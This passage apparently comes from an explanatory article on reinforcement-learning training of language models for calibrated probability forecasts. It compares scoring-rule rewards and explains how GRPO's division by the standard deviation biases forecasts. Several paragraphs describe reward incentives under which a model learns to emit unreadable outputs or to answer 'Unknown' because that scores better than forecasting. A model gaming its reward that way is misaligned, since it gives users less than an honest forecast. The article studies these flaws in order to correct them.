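The larger bonus for accuracy makes training reinforce a rare right guess much more strongly. Suppose the model makes eight guesses at a hard question, states 5% confidence each time, and gets one right. Under the one-guess score, the right guess earns 0.0975 and each wrong guess earns −0.0025, which gives the right guess an advantage of 0.0875 over the group's mean. The larger bonus raises that advantage to 0.9625, or 11 times as much.

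Overconfidence may also have encouraged the model to say "Unknown". Under the one-guess score, refusing never beats a guess with accurate confidence. But a model that states 10% confidence in answers that are right 3% of the time averages −0.004, slightly worse than the 0 it would get for saying "Unknown" with zero confidence. Stating 3% would be better than either, but would average only 0.0009.

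Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a bonus of 1 does not always reduce accuracy much on hard questions. When both relevant texts were missing from the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 20.3% of the time with this bonus and 21.0% when rewarded for accuracy alone. The difference was larger for Qwen 3 4B, which was right 18.9% of the time with the bonus and 21.3% without it. Chandak and colleagues' questions may have been harder to learn from, because their model was right only about 19% of the time before training and could not look up the events the answers concerned.

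### Comparing five proper rules

For yes-or-no questions, which avoid the refusal trap, developers can choose among many proper rules. In 2026 Turtel and colleagues trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b separately with the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores and with two rules from the beta family. They trained on 7,076 questions made from news events, tested on 965 others, and collected five forecasts per test question from each model.

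| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

The calibration error here is the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten bins, whereas Murphy's decomposition uses the squared gap. Lower is better in all three columns.

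All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Relative to that baseline, the untrained model's skill score was about 9% and the Brier-trained model's was about 19%.

The differences among the rules are less certain. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log loss, but Turtel and colleagues ran most of the training only once per rule. When they repeated the training three times for the Brier and log rewards, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a much wider gap than the one between the two averages.

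The log reward's advantage in calibration looks more credible, since the average calibration error in the repeated runs was 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward. But the worst log-trained model was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the forecast errors into bias, lack of information and random noise. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and noise. This pattern held in the repeated runs. The Brier reward may therefore suit a developer who combines several forecasts, because averaging removes some of the noise. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

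The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst of the trained models, perhaps because this rule puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50%. Most of the events did not happen, so good forecasts were often low, and the rule gives nearly the same score to different low probabilities. But Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every rule, and Beta(8,8) might have done better with settings chosen for it.

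### Penalties for unreadable forecasts

Training also needs a default score for outputs from which the program can't read a probability. In the five-rule experiment, such an output received −1 under the Brier and beta rewards, 0 under the spherical reward and −8 under the log reward. Turtel and colleagues chose these numbers so that an unreadable output would never score higher than the worst valid forecast. Under the log reward, for example, the lowest score a valid forecast could receive was about −6.9, because they limited how extreme a probability could be.

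A milder penalty can make unreadable outputs more common. Suppose a developer trains with the soft Brier default, which gives an unreadable output a loss of 0.25, and the model says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time. Its forecasts have an average loss of 0.33. An unreadable output does worse than these forecasts when the event happens, but its advantage is positive on average because it does much better when the event does not happen. Learning to say 60% would lower the average loss only slightly further, to 0.24. Training might therefore teach the model to produce unreadable outputs before it learns better probabilities.

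Under Chandak and colleagues' reward, a model can express complete uncertainty by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earns 0. An output without a readable answer and probability incurs a penalty of 1, which gives the model a strong reason to follow the format.

### When dividing by the spread makes a proper rule improper

A further step in standard GRPO can undo the incentive to report honest probabilities. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps training updates similar in size from one question to the next. But the standard deviation of Brier rewards depends on the outcome, as it did with the rescaled scores in the SAGE study.

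In the earlier example with four forecasts of rain, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.13 if it rains and 0.24 if it stays dry. Dividing by these numbers gives:

| Forecast | Divided advantage if it rains | Divided advantage if it stays dry | Average at a 70% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.12 | −1.50 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| 60% | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 40% | −1.58 | 1.25 | −0.73 |

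The 90% forecast now has the highest average advantage, although the true chance of rain is still 70%. Without the division, its large loss on dry days outweighed its small gains on rainy ones. The division shrinks the loss more than it shrinks the gains.

The bias grows as the forecasts in a group become more alike. Suppose they are all close to an average of m, and one of them is higher than the average by a small amount d. Its advantage is about 2(1 − m)d if the event happens and −2md if it does not. For an event with probability q, the average gain from a higher forecast is therefore proportional to

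q(1 − m) − (1 − q)m = q − m

Training raises the forecasts while m is below q and lowers them while it is above, so they settle at the honest probability. The standard deviation of the rewards is also proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it does not. Dividing by it cancels these factors, and the average gain becomes proportional to

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, whatever the current forecasts are. Training therefore keeps pushing the forecasts toward 100% for likely events and toward 0% for unlikely ones, much as training on the absolute error would.

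In 2025, Turtel and colleagues compared standard GRPO with an otherwise identical version that left out the division. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were in these ranges.

Many Polymarket questions concern unlikely events, so extreme forecasts are not necessarily wrong. But the model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were merely unlikely. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, it wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. In another forecast it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1".

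Without the division, some of the model's outputs switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for these faults. They then trained a version without the division on a set with 100,000 more questions. Its calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model.

Later developers have often left out the division too. Chandak and colleagues omitted it to make training more stable, and Tan and colleagues omitted it because Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had found that standard GRPO biases calibration. In the five-rule experiment, Turtel and colleagues also dropped a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the reward depends on more than the scoring rule, and the original model's forecasts can earn a higher reward than more accurate ones.

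Levy's description of GRPO includes the division, which may help explain why training on random outcomes worked so unreliably. The problem does not arise when the target is a market price, because that target does not depend on the outcome. The forecast closest to the price always has the highest reward in its group, and dividing all the advantages by the same positive number cannot change that.
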